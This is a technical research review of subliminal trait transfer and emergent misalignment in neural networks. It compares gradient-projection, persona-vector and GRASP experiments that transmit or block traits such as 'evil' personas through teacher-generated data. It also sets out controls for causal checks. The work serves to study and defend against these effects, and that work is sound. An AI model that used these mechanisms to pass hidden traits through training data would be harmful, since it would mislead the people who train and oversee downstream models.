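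The ten digit outputs may cause a larger problem. They have 2,570 weights and biases of their own. The student's training involves only the other three outputs, so in an ordinary run the gradient for these parameters is exactly zero and they never change. The trait gradient for them is not zero, so subtracting a multiple of it, as the formula requires, gives them a nonzero gradient. The next training step then moves them in the direction that raises the trait loss.

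Adam can turn this small effect into a large one. Take a network with three parameters, where the third belongs to the digit outputs:

- The training gradient is (1, −0.98, 0) and the trait gradient is (1, 1, 1). Their cosine is about 0.008, close to the measured mean.
- The projected gradient is about (0.993, −0.987, −0.007), which is orthogonal to the trait gradient.
- Adam's first step depends almost entirely on signs, so it changes the parameters by (−η, +η, +η). The third parameter moves as far as the others, although its gradient is about 150 times smaller.
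- To first order, the trait loss rises by η. Without the projection, the same kind of step would have changed it by −η + η = 0.

Later steps are less extreme, but Adam still scales up the gradients for the digit outputs, because these outputs receive only the small gradients that projection creates. At the learning rate of 0.0003, 295 steps in a consistent direction could move a weight by almost 0.09. A common default initializes the weights of such a layer between −0.0625 and 0.0625, so the projection could change them substantially.

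The projection would also leave some alignment in the hidden layers. The inner product with the trait gradient is zero only across the whole network, so any harm in the digit outputs balances an equal benefit elsewhere. In the example, the first two entries of the projected gradient still have a positive inner product with the trait gradient, 0.993 − 0.987, and the third entry cancels it. A student could keep learning useful features in its hidden layers while the projection damaged the weights that turn those features into answers.

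Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, provide evidence that these weights matter. Students in a similar digit network reached 64.3 per cent accuracy. This fell to 38.0 per cent when the three extra outputs were given new random weights, and to 9.3 per cent when all 13 outputs were. The student can use what its hidden layers have learned only if its digit outputs still fit them.

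This explanation assumes that Kitkana and Arora projected the gradient of the whole network, as their formula states. A researcher could easily test the explanation by restoring the digit outputs to their starting values at the end of a projected run and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy stayed near 10 per cent, the projection had stopped the hidden layers from learning, but if it recovered, the projection had mostly damaged the outputs. Another test would be to project only the hidden layers' gradients.

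Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent would also help, because the tiny gradient on the digit outputs would then produce only a tiny change. This is feasible, since *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in a digit network still learned the trait without Adam.

### The trait gradient and the missing control

In the ordinary runs, Kitkana and Arora computed the trait gradient on all 10,000 held-out digits. In the projected runs, they used a single minibatch to save computation. Noise in that estimate would have left some of the true alignment in place despite the zero cosine, which would normally weaken the intervention. If the minibatch had 1,024 examples, like their training batches, the noise was probably modest early in training, when the gradient was strong. If projection still reduced accuracy to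 chance with a poor estimate, that would be another reason to suspect that it did more than remove alignment.

The paper also doesn't report a control that removes an irrelevant direction. Projecting out a random vector would change the gradient too little, since the cosine between them would typically be only about 0.002 in a network of this size. A matched control would have to remove a component as large as the aligned one.

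Even that control would not address the main problem if its effect were spread evenly over the network, because the digit outputs hold fewer than 1 per cent of the parameters. A closer control would use the gradient of the same loss on the same images with shuffled labels, which also acts on the digit outputs. If projecting away from that gradient left accuracy near 55 per cent, the original result would look specific to the trait. If accuracy instead fell to 10 per cent, the projection would be harmful whether or not it removed anything useful.

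The experiment therefore shows that this intervention stopped the trait. This makes it plausible that alignment was necessary, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of losing alignment from the effect of damaging the digit outputs.

### Weakening alignment instead of removing it

Liminal training penalizes the student when its outputs move away from those of the starting model. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data, then fades to zero by the end of training. *Liminal Training* (2025) proposed the method after finding that two small Qwen models picked up traits in a sharp burst during the first 10 to 20 steps of fine-tuning.

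In the digit network, the penalty lowered alignment during the first pass and slowed the fall in the trait loss. As the penalty faded, the trait loss fell faster, and the students finished at 48.97 per cent. This differs from ordinary training by 6.3 points, which is more than four standard errors with 100 seeds for each method, so the defence had a real but small effect. Kitkana and Arora conclude that a defence has to cancel the aligned component where the first-order effect dominates. The result also fits a simpler description, in which the penalty delayed the students' learning of the three extra outputs and they then had time to catch up.

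The defence did better in language models. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on number sequences raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for liminal training. When the training data were worked solutions to mathematics problems, the increases were 3.32 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.85 with liminal training. Mathematics accuracy rose by nearly the same amount under both, 23.0 and 22.2 points respectively. Applying the penalty early worked better than applying it late.

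The results may differ from those of the digit network partly because the two experiments measured different things. Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the trait probability over checkpoints throughout training, because it often spiked and then fell. A defence that only delayed the trait would lower that average even if the final model were unchanged. The digit experiment used final accuracy, which would not change in that case.

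Other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point can strengthen subliminal transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning, and 87 per cent of the time with the most restricted form of LoRA, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a single direction. Penalties on the size of the weight changes also strengthened transfer.

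These penalties differ from liminal training, which restricts changes in the model's outputs and loosens that restriction over time, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. They show that a smaller change to the model isn't necessarily safer. Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to fit the teacher's numbers.

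### Other accounts of the digit network

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why alignment would be weak but persistent. It splits the effect of each student step on the digit outputs into three parts. One part always favours what the teacher learned. The other two come from changes in the network during training and from the teacher's other training images. If these two average to zero, the favourable part builds up over many steps. The theory assumes this averaging, and the experiments don't measure the three parts separately.

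The control experiment supports the alignment account. Students that shared the teacher's starting parameters reached 75.16 per cent accuracy, and their training steps had a small, mostly positive component in the direction that improves digit recognition. Students with different starting parameters reached 9.52 per cent, and that component stayed near zero. The comparison links alignment to the trait without editing any gradients, so the damage that projection may cause can't explain the difference. But when the starting parameters differ, the student's digit outputs also no longer fit the teacher's hidden layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

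Chauhan and Shah argue that the student learns the trait by aligning its internal representations with the teacher's. Freezing the student's first layer cut accuracy from 42.3 to 15.2 per cent, while freezing the output layer cut it only to 38.2, so most of the important learning happens in the first layer. When they trained students on the averaged outputs of several teachers with different starting parameters, accuracy fell from 64.3 per cent with one teacher to 19.8 with five, although the averaged outputs carried about as much information about the digit labels as a single teacher's.

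They measured similarity with CKA, which compares the activity of two networks' hidden layers on the same inputs. As they moved the teacher's starting point away from the student's, CKA and the student's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. CKA is less reliable across experiments. In this experiment, transfer ended completely only below a CKA of about 0.70, but when they instead raised the teacher's learning rate until students fell to chance, CKA was still 0.89.

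This account is compatible with the gradient-based one. Gradient alignment describes the effect of each step, and those steps could produce similar representations. Both accounts predict that transfer will fail without a shared initialization, so its failure doesn't favor either one.

### Do the same explanations hold for language models?

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) traces the signal in the data to divergence tokens, the rare points in a text where teachers with different biases would continue differently. Blank and colleagues study the student instead, and argue that it learns a steering vector from this signal, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity.

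Researchers first measured how prompting the teacher to love cats shifted its activity. When they removed the direction of this shift from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, students no longer learned the preference. Students fine-tuned on the unaltered numbers developed a similar direction of their own, and undoing their change along it removed more than half of the preference. These interventions act on both the teacher and the finished student, so they are good evidence that the direction matters.

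Blank and colleagues' gradient measurements resemble those from the digit network. The gradient on the teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the steering vector. However, the student learned the preference with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both runs reached a similar training loss. Blank and colleagues found that a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the plain gradient descent updates and outweighed the component. Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent can also transmit a preference if the student trains on enough different examples, so Adam isn't necessary. Still, a small aligned component was present in a setting where only one of two optimizers produced the trait.

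The steering-vector account doesn't explain how the digit student learns. Adding a fixed vector to a layer is equivalent to changing its biases, so Blank and colleagues trained only a digit student's biases. Its accuracy stayed close to 10 per cent, and they left the digit case unexplained. A projection result from the digit network therefore may not hold for language models, where the student could learn the trait differently.

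Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, looked for a gradual accumulation of weak effects in language models. They scored each training example by how much more likely the teacher's biased prompt made it. These scores correlated only 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of one training step on a measure of the trait, but 0.77 to 0.85 with the drift over 200 steps. This fits the idea that weak effects add up. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first correlations use 1,000 individual examples and the second use ten group averages, which are much less noisy.

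They then penalised drift along the trait direction during training. In students of a malicious teacher, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The penalty requires a measure of the trait in advance, as Kitkana and Arora needed labelled digits to compute a trait gradient. They acknowledge that this limits projection as a defence, since a trainer often won't know which trait to look for.

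Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to remove that requirement. They reason that a teacher's trait should affect all the data the teacher generates, while the skills needed vary by task. They therefore look for a direction in the weights shared by students trained on different datasets from the same teacher. Without trait labels, they recovered the animal preferences in the tests of Cloud and colleagues. Projecting out the direction suppressed those preferences with almost no effect on the students' task performance.

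## What happened when gradient directions were tested in other training runs?

The digit experiment could not show whether projection removed a cause of the trait or damaged the outputs that express it. Between April and July 2026, four other studies removed, kept or reversed particular directions during training and measured what the models learned. One used a tiny transformer, and the others used language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they did not all change the same kind of gradient.

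The gradients compared so far are weight gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each parameter. An activation gradient measures how the loss changes with each number in the model's internal activity as it processes a token. It is one of the two factors of a weight gradient, as the formula for a single layer showed. An optimizer changes only weights, so if a researcher removes a component from the activation gradient, the resulting weight changes can still move the activity along the removed direction.

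### Directions that learning did not need

Xu tested weight gradients in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97, where 60 + 50 gives 13. Such a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new sums correctly only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking.

Xu took the gradients of the attention weights over a window of 20 checkpoints and extracted the three directions that accounted for most of their squared length. Xu used the network's sensitivity to its inputs as a measure of the features it had learned. Nudging the weights along the three directions changed this sensitivity 100 to 330 times as much as nudging them in random directions. This made the three directions look central to learning.

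Xu then trained the network under five conditions, with three random seeds for each. The control used the ordinary gradient. The other four conditions either removed three directions from the attention weights' training signal or kept only those three. The three directions were either the coupled ones or random ones redrawn at every step. The rest of the network trained normally. The table gives the average step at which accuracy on new addition problems reached 98 per cent.

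| Condition | Projection before AdamW | Projection after AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3,358 | 3,342 |
| Coupled directions removed | 3,300 | 2,758 |
| Random directions removed | 3,358 | 3,417 |
| Only coupled directions kept | 1,525 | 1,683 |
| Only random directions kept | 1,425 | 1,467 |

Removing the coupled directions before the optimizer changed the average by less than 2 per cent. Keeping only those directions made the network learn 2.20 times as fast, but keeping random directions instead made it learn 2.36 times as fast, so the speedup doesn't show that the coupled directions are important. Xu concludes that limiting the attention update to any three dimensions speeds up learning.

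Another possibility is that the attention weights barely need to change for the network to learn this task. There are 131,072 of them, so projecting a vector onto three random directions keeps on average only about √(3/131,072), or 0.5 per cent, of its length. Projecting the finished update therefore leaves the attention weights nearly frozen. If the projection comes before AdamW, the optimizer scales what is left back up, but the steps are mostly random, because the projected gradient has a cosine of only about 0.005 with the full one. The network learned faster in both cases. Training it with frozen attention weights would show whether they need to change at all.

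### Projecting before or after the optimizer

When Xu removed the coupled directions from AdamW's finished update, the network learned addition 1.21 times as fast as the control. It was faster with all three seeds, and removing random directions had no such effect, so the speed-up looked specific to the coupled directions. For multiplication, the average speed-up was 1.09 times, and the network learned more slowly than its control with one of the three seeds.

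The effect on addition vanished when Xu projected the gradient before passing it to AdamW. Xu attributes the earlier speed-up to the optimizer's running averages. If the projection comes last, AdamW computes those averages from the full gradient, so the removed directions still influence the step.

Projecting the finished update also removes weight decay along the chosen directions, whereas projecting the gradient leaves it in place. Grokking in this network depends on weight decay. Xu ran the control and both "keep only" conditions without it, using one seed, and none led to grokking within 8,000 steps. The change in decay could therefore have contributed to the speed-up.

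Projecting first is not a perfect test either, because AdamW's rescaling can put part of a removed direction back into the update. Xu doesn't report how much of the update still lay along the coupled directions. The experiment therefore shows that the network did not need the removed component of its gradient, which is slightly weaker than showing that its weights did not need to move in those directions.

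### Reversing a component of the gradient

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) worked with activation gradients. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,681 chat examples in which the assistant gives malicious advice. They tested a direction called a persona vector, which is the model's average activity on "evil" answers minus its average on answers with the opposite character.

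They measured the negative of the gradient, so a positive cosine means that training pushes the model's activity towards the trait. At layer 20, the average cosine before training was 0.0122. To test whether this small push mattered, they changed the gradient at every token, at the output of all 28 layers, for one pass through the data. Let g be the negative activation gradient, v the persona vector scaled to length 1, and s = g · v. They used three interventions:

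- Removal: replace g with g − sv.
- Forcing against the trait: replace g with g − sv − |s|v.
- Forcing towards the trait: replace g with g − sv + |s|v.

A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

| Training | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced against the trait | Forced towards the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil data | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
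| Evil data, random direction instead | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Harmless data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Removing the component made no measurable difference, with standard errors of about 1 point. Forcing it to oppose the trait almost eliminated the trait, and forcing it to favour the trait produced the trait even when the training data was harmless. The same changes along a random direction had little effect.

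### Why removal and reversal give different answers

Removing a component tests whether the model can learn the trait without it, while reversing the component tests whether a push in the opposite direction can prevent the trait. The reversed push might prevent the trait even if the original push contributed nothing to it.

The reversed push can also be much stronger than the original. Suppose the components at four tokens are 3, −2, 2 and −2. They mostly cancel, leaving a total push of 1 towards the trait. Removing the components changes the total to 0. Forcing every component to oppose the trait gives −3, −2, −2 and −2, a total push of 9 against the trait, which is nine times as strong as the original.

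The one-sided projection in the digit experiment lies between these two interventions. It would turn the same four numbers into 0, −2, 0 and −2, a total of −4. If a trait disappears under this projection, it may have depended on the positive components, or the remaining negative components may have suppressed it.

The activity can also keep moving along the chosen direction after removal. To first order, and ignoring the influence of other tokens, a plain gradient step changes a token's activity by ηJJᵀg, where J is the matrix of that activity's derivatives with respect to the weights. Unless JJᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, a push in one direction can move the activity in others.

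Suppose the activity has two entries, the first lies along the evil direction, and JJᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A push of (0.1, 3) changes the activity by η(3.2, 6.1). Setting the first entry of the push to zero still changes the activity by η(3, 6), so about 94 per cent of the movement along the evil direction remains. Setting that entry to −4 changes the activity by η(−5, 2), which reverses the movement along the evil direction.

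Grant and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the real model. After one plain gradient step, the change in activity had a positive cosine with the negative activation gradient, but the two directions differed. Their removal result shows that the trait can appear without this component of the gradient, but because of the mismatch, the activity may still have moved along the persona vector.

The reversal interventions also made the model's answers less coherent. Forcing the gradient towards the trait reduced coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 on a 100-point scale, so the score of 96.1 comes from a badly damaged model. Forcing it against the trait reduced coherence only to 81.8, which makes the score of 0.5 more convincing. But when Grant and colleagues continued that intervention for three passes through the data, the model's activity along the evil direction moved from −22.8 to −859.8 and its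 answers became incoherent.

The random control followed the same procedure but may have been a weaker intervention. The forced component has magnitude |s|, which may be smaller along a random direction than along one that matters in the model.

### Can the activation gradient predict a defence?

Grant and colleagues designed these tests to explain two defences. Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting does something similar with a prompt that asks for the trait. Preventative steering changed the average cosine from 0.0122 to −0.0214, so training pushed the model away from the trait. Inoculation prompting brought the cosine to 0.0023, close to zero.

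Removing the component weakened preventative steering, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. Random-direction interventions under the same defence gave scores between 20.8 and 31.0, so the increase is unlikely to be noise. The component therefore explains part of that defence's effect. Under inoculation prompting, removing the component barely changed the score, from 1.2 to 1.1, so that defence must work mainly in another way.

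The cosine, measured before any fine-tuning, correctly predicted an asymmetry between two traits. Adding the evil vector made the gradient point against both evil and sycophancy, while adding a sycophancy vector made it point against sycophancy only. Compared with training without a defence, training with the evil vector cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while training with the sycophancy vector cut evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

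However, the size of the change did not reliably indicate how strong the defence was. In a Llama model, preventative steering changed the cosine more than inoculation prompting did, but the final evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

### Removing a persona from the activity

Nadaf removed persona directions from the model's activity as well as from its gradient. In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. To find the directions, Nadaf had the original model read the same answers after two prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activity gave a subspace of up to four directions at each of three middle layers.

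Let h be the activation at one of those layers, and let the orthonormal columns of Q be that layer's persona directions. On every forward pass during fine-tuning, Nadaf replaced h with h − QQᵀh, which removes those directions from the activation. The backward pass goes through the same operation, which also removes them from the activation gradient reaching earlier layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model.

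In separate runs, Nadaf trained only the two types of matrix that write to the model's running activity, and projected their weight gradients instead. These runs need their own control because Nadaf trained fewer matrices in them.

| Training | Broadly misaligned answers | Answers that followed the narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activity | 0.0% | 0.0% |
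| Random subspace removed from activity | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Two matrix types, ordinary weight gradient | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona component removed from weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only persona component of weight gradient kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the persona subspace from the model's activity eliminated broad misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions at the same layers had almost no effect. Nadaf notes that the random subspace was not matched to the persona subspace for how strongly the model uses it. Four random directions out of 5,120 hold about 0.08 per cent of the squared length of a typical activity vector, so part of the difference could come from removing activity the model relies on.

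The model also stopped giving the reckless financial advice it had been trained to give, so the projection didn't separate broad misalignment from the narrow task. Nadaf had required the task score to stay within 5 points of the ordinary model's, but it fell by 90. The misalignment and task scores are not independent, because a judge rates both on the same alignment scale and reckless financial advice counts as low alignment. A benign fine-tune kept its full task score under the same projection, but that would also happen if the projection raised alignment in general.

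These results have at least two possible explanations. The projection may have stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Alternatively, the model may have learned it in a form that works only while the persona directions are missing, so that restoring them for the test hid what it had learned. Testing the same model with the projection left on would help distinguish these explanations.

Grant and colleagues removed a persona direction only from the gradient and saw no effect, whereas Nadaf also removed it from the activity and saw a complete effect. This suggests that the change to the activity caused the effect, but the studies also used different models, training data and numbers of directions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

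### Adding the persona and steering away from it

Nadaf also added the leading persona direction to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning. A shift of 20 per cent of the activations' typical length made 5.6 per cent of answers misaligned, and a shift of 30 per cent made 45.4 per cent misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no misaligned answers at either strength. At a shift of 50 per cent, only 4.7 per cent of answers were coherent, so the stronger settings provide little evidence about misalignment.

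This shows that activity along the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces it in the same way. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from a model that was already misaligned, its misalignment rate fell from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent after removing a random subspace. The persona subspace may therefore account for only part of the misalignment once training has finished, though removing it at that stage may also be a weaker intervention.

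*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) offers some independent support. By Nadaf's account, removing a persona direction from the model's activations during LoRA training on insecure code cut misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while removing a random direction cut it only to 4.4 per cent. The model kept its narrow coding skill even though broad misalignment fell.

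They also subtracted a multiple of a persona vector during training instead of projecting it out. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised misalignment from about 24 to about 51 per cent, while subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it. They argue that subtraction makes the model's activity along the persona vector strongly negative, and that training compensates by pushing it back towards the trait.

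This is the opposite of preventative steering, where adding the vector makes training push away from the trait. An intervention that moves the activity away from a trait can therefore make the gradient point more strongly towards it. The result comes from one training run per condition.

### The same projection on weight gradients

Removing the persona component from the weight gradient left both the misalignment rate and the task score almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need that component to become misaligned. The persona directions may still matter, because a weight change can affect activity along them indirectly. For example, an early layer can write along some other direction, which a later layer converts into activity along the persona direction.

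The model trained with only the persona component of the gradient still gave misaligned answers 11.5 per cent of the time. In this run, before AdamW rescaled the gradient, each matrix's gradient could change that matrix's output along at most 12 of 5,120 directions. So this small part of the gradient could produce some misalignment, although removing it prevented none. We would expect both results if several parts of the gradient could each cause misalignment.

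However, Nadaf did not run a condition that kept a random component of the same size, and Xu's random directions show why such a control matters. Training a model through any 12 output directions might make it somewhat misaligned, in which case the 11.5 per cent would not be evidence about the persona.

Nadaf also applied the weight-gradient projection to a different subspace, made up of eight directions taken from the weight changes in three finished models that had become misaligned. In an ordinary fine-tune, 17.1 per cent of the squared length of the relevant weight factors lay in this subspace, compared with an expected 0.16 per cent for a random one. Projection reduced that share to 0.08 per cent.

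The judged misalignment rate fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. The misalignment margin changed by −0.541 with the learned subspace and by −0.149 with a random one. The projection also made the model much less able to write as a villain when asked. The evidence for a specific effect is weak because each condition had one training run, but it suggests that the choice of directions matters.

### A weight-gradient projection that worked

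Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reported a much larger effect in May 2026. Their method, GRASP, is the one described earlier that blocks each matrix's strongest direction of change from an ordinary fine-tune. If that direction has output part u and input part v, both scaled to length 1, GRASP replaces each gradient matrix G with

G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

Researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code. As a comparison, they removed the part of the weight gradients that lay along a labelled direction, which they computed from the difference in activity between misaligned and aligned answers. The task score is the percentage of held-out coding prompts that the model answers with vulnerable code. The original model scored 39.9%.

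| Training | Passes through the data | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9 |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |
| Labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6 |

GRASP eliminated measured misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance, but it needed an extra pass through the data. Much of the fall from 59.1 per cent may have come from the model staying coherent, because most of the answers counted in that figure were incoherent. The fall from 4.0 per cent to zero is clearer evidence about misalignment and is based on 800 answers per model.

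The labelled direction seemed to work after one pass, but there was no ordinary model with the same amount of training for comparison. After two passes, misalignment among coherent answers was 3.3 per cent, close to the ordinary model's 4.0. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had come to encode the persona in new directions.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. GRASP cut misalignment from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent and left the task score unchanged at 2.28 out of 5. When directions obtained from the same weight changes were instead removed from the model's activity during training, misalignment fell only to 1.3 per cent. Nadaf, by contrast, found that projecting the activity had a large effect and projecting the weight gradient had none. Both results would make sense if directions found in weight changes work best on weight gradients and those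 found in activity work best on activity.

### Why did GRASP succeed where Nadaf's projection failed?

The direction is the most likely explanation, because it determines how much of the update a projection removes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the direction that GRASP blocked accounted for an average of about 60 per cent of the squared length of each matrix's ordinary weight change. Nadaf's persona directions came from the original model's activity and probably accounted for far less. In already misaligned models, a persona component built in a similar way made up 0.3 per cent of the total weight change.

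Nadaf's subspace from finished models lies between these cases, at 17.1 per cent, and had a small effect. The three figures come from different models and are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that projection has a larger effect when it removes more of the change that training would otherwise have made.

GRASP also kept the blocked direction almost entirely out of the final weight change. In the medical experiment, the average absolute cosine between a matrix's weight change and that direction was 0.718 after ordinary training and 0.015 with GRASP, so the optimizer had restored very little of it. Nadaf doesn't report a comparable figure for the persona directions.

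It is less clear that the blocked direction represents a persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that it does under certain assumptions, including that the persona contributes a much larger consistent gradient than the task. If m is the ratio of the task's consistent gradient to the persona's, and the task is spread evenly over r directions, then with enough data the persona's match with the direction found is at least

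1 − 2m/√r

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's gradient is five times as large as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the bound is 0.92. If the gradients are equally large and the task covers four directions, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

They infer that the assumptions hold, mainly because of the shape of the weight changes and because the misalignment disappeared while the model still learned the task. But the strongest direction could also be a general effect of fine-tuning, such as a change in style. Blocking it might then prevent broad changes in behaviour while the model learned the task through other directions. Like the digit experiment, the study has no control that removes an equally large but irrelevant component.

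The choice of layers and matrices is a less likely explanation. GRASP projected the gradients of seven types of matrix in every layer, while Nadaf trained and projected only two types. Training could not have bypassed Nadaf's projection by changing other matrices, because Nadaf did not train them. It could still have changed the two trained types along the remaining directions.

The models and data may matter more. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 26.7 per cent of the time without projection, while 4.0 and 2.7 per cent of coherent answers in the GRASP experiments were misaligned. A stronger tendency towards misalignment may be harder to block. Training on financial advice may also produce misalignment through more directions than training on insecure code does.

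Training time probably doesn't explain the difference. Nadaf trained for one pass through the data, while the coding model trained with GRASP for up to three. More training gives a model more opportunity to become misaligned despite the projection, as seemed to happen with the labelled direction, but misalignment did not return under GRASP.

Running GRASP on Nadaf's model and financial data could reconcile the two studies. If GRASP prevented misalignment there, the source of the directions would best explain the different results. If it failed, the model or the data would be a more likely explanation.

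## What should a causal check include?

None of these experiments ran every comparison its conclusion needed. For example, Kitkana and Arora did not test the effect of removing an equally large but irrelevant component, and Nadaf did not test the effect of keeping one. A full check of the claim "signal A produced trait B partly through gradient alignment" has to show that A produced B. It also has to show that B weakens because the aligned component of A's gradient is gone, rather than because of a side effect of removing it.

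### Fixing the claim

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define a causal effect relative to a particular training recipe, which covers everything the trainer controls, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. The effect of a change to the recipe is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The claim about A and B involves two such changes, so it needs three average scores on a test of the trait:

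- Y₁, after ordinary training with A
- Y₀, after the same training without A
- Y₂, after training with A but without its aligned component

The total effect of A is Y₁ − Y₀, and the part that depends on the aligned component is Y₁ − Y₂. In the digit experiment, both differences are about 45 points, so alignment seems to account for the whole trait. The controls below test whether Y₁ − Y₂ comes from alignment. Even if it does, it is not strictly a share of the total, because several components of the gradient can each be necessary, and then their effects add up to more than Y₁ − Y₀.

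The experimenter should decide what will replace A, the insecure code, before running anything. A run that drops it also trains for fewer steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the code's content from the effect of less training. Replacing the insecure code with secure code or ordinary chat keeps the number of steps the same, but ordinary chat also changes the subject matter.

The behavioural test should be separate from the trait loss, because the projection acts on that loss directly. Its rules should be set in advance, including when to run it and how to treat incoherent answers. In the GRASP experiment, incoherent answers made up most of the ordinary model's misaligned answers. It is also useful to start with a short run trained directly on the trait loss. If that run doesn't raise the behavioural score, the loss is a poor measure of the trait, and projecting its gradient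 wouldn't test the trait's role.

### Four interventions in order of cost

| Intervention | What it holds fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One real step, with the loss measured before and after | Parameters, optimizer state and batch | Does A's update lower B's loss at this point? |
| Branches from one checkpoint | All training before the checkpoint | Does alignment matter over the next few hundred steps? |
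| Projection throughout training | A's data and the rest of the recipe | Can B appear without the aligned component? |
| Retraining without A | Everything except A | Did A produce B at all? |

The one-step test is a form of lookahead affinity, which Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, developed to decide which tasks to train together. They take a step on task A, measure task B's loss on the same batch, and compute

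affinity of A on B = 1 − (B's loss after the step) / (B's loss before the step)

If a training step on A lowers B's loss from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity of A on B is 0.01. Unlike the cosine, affinity reflects gradient length and curvature, and the affinity of A on B can differ from that of B on A. Fifty and colleagues define it for plain gradient descent. For a run that uses Adam, the experimenter should take the step with a copy of the run's optimizer, including its running averages. If A is one of several signals, the experimenter can take one step that uses all the signals and another that leaves out A, both from the same saved state, then compare B's loss after each.

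Fifty and colleagues got better accuracy when they grouped nine CelebA face attributes by affinity than by gradient cosine. On Taskonomy the two methods did equally well, but affinity took 140 fewer GPU-hours to compute. Measuring affinity every 10 steps worked as well as measuring it at every step, but measuring every 100 steps lost more than half of the advantage over random groups.

Affinity predicts the final result less reliably for a single pair of tasks. When Fifty and colleagues used it to choose one training partner for each of nine attributes, they got the best partner for two and the worst for another. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size also changed which groups were best, so a one-step test should use the same settings as the run it is meant to explain. Fifty and colleagues warn that people could mistake high affinity for a causal relationship between the tasks.

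Branching tests a longer stretch of training by running two copies of a checkpoint on the same batches, one of them with the aligned component removed. Returning both copies to ordinary training then shows whether the difference lasts or the altered copy catches up. Two 300-step branches from each of five checkpoints take 3,000 steps, less than a third of a 10,000-step run. One checkpoint should be close to the start, because a branch can't show the effect of earlier steps.

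Projecting throughout training requires an extra backward pass at every step to compute the trait gradient, which roughly doubles the computation if the batches are the same size.

Only retraining without A measures A's total effect on B. If A is a fine-tuning dataset, this takes no more compute than the original fine-tuning and should be done early, because there is nothing to explain if B appears without A. If A was part of pretraining, retraining takes by far the most compute of the four checks.

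Removing only some of A's examples requires the extra step of choosing them, which usually takes little compute. *Follow the Gradient* scored all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight GPUs, whereas testing the choice meant retraining several models. The removed examples shared some features, such as failed attempts to run code, but the paper describes these patterns as only suggestive. To test one pattern, a researcher would have to remove only the examples with that feature and retrain.

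### Controls for what the projection removes

The experiment should include a two-sided projection, which removes the component whatever its sign, because a one-sided projection can itself push against B. If B disappears only under the one-sided projection, the likely reason is the remaining push against B.

Disturbing the gradient in any direction might weaken B. A sham control tests for this by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the component that the real projection removes. Projecting out a random direction instead would remove too little for a fair comparison.

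The random vector should match the real component's length in each layer, not just overall. Otherwise it may miss the part of the network that the real projection damages, such as the digit outputs in the digit experiment. It should also change direction between steps about as much as the trait gradient does. Over 295 steps, equal subtractions in a constant direction add up to 295 times the length of one, but in independent random directions they add up to only about 17 times that length.

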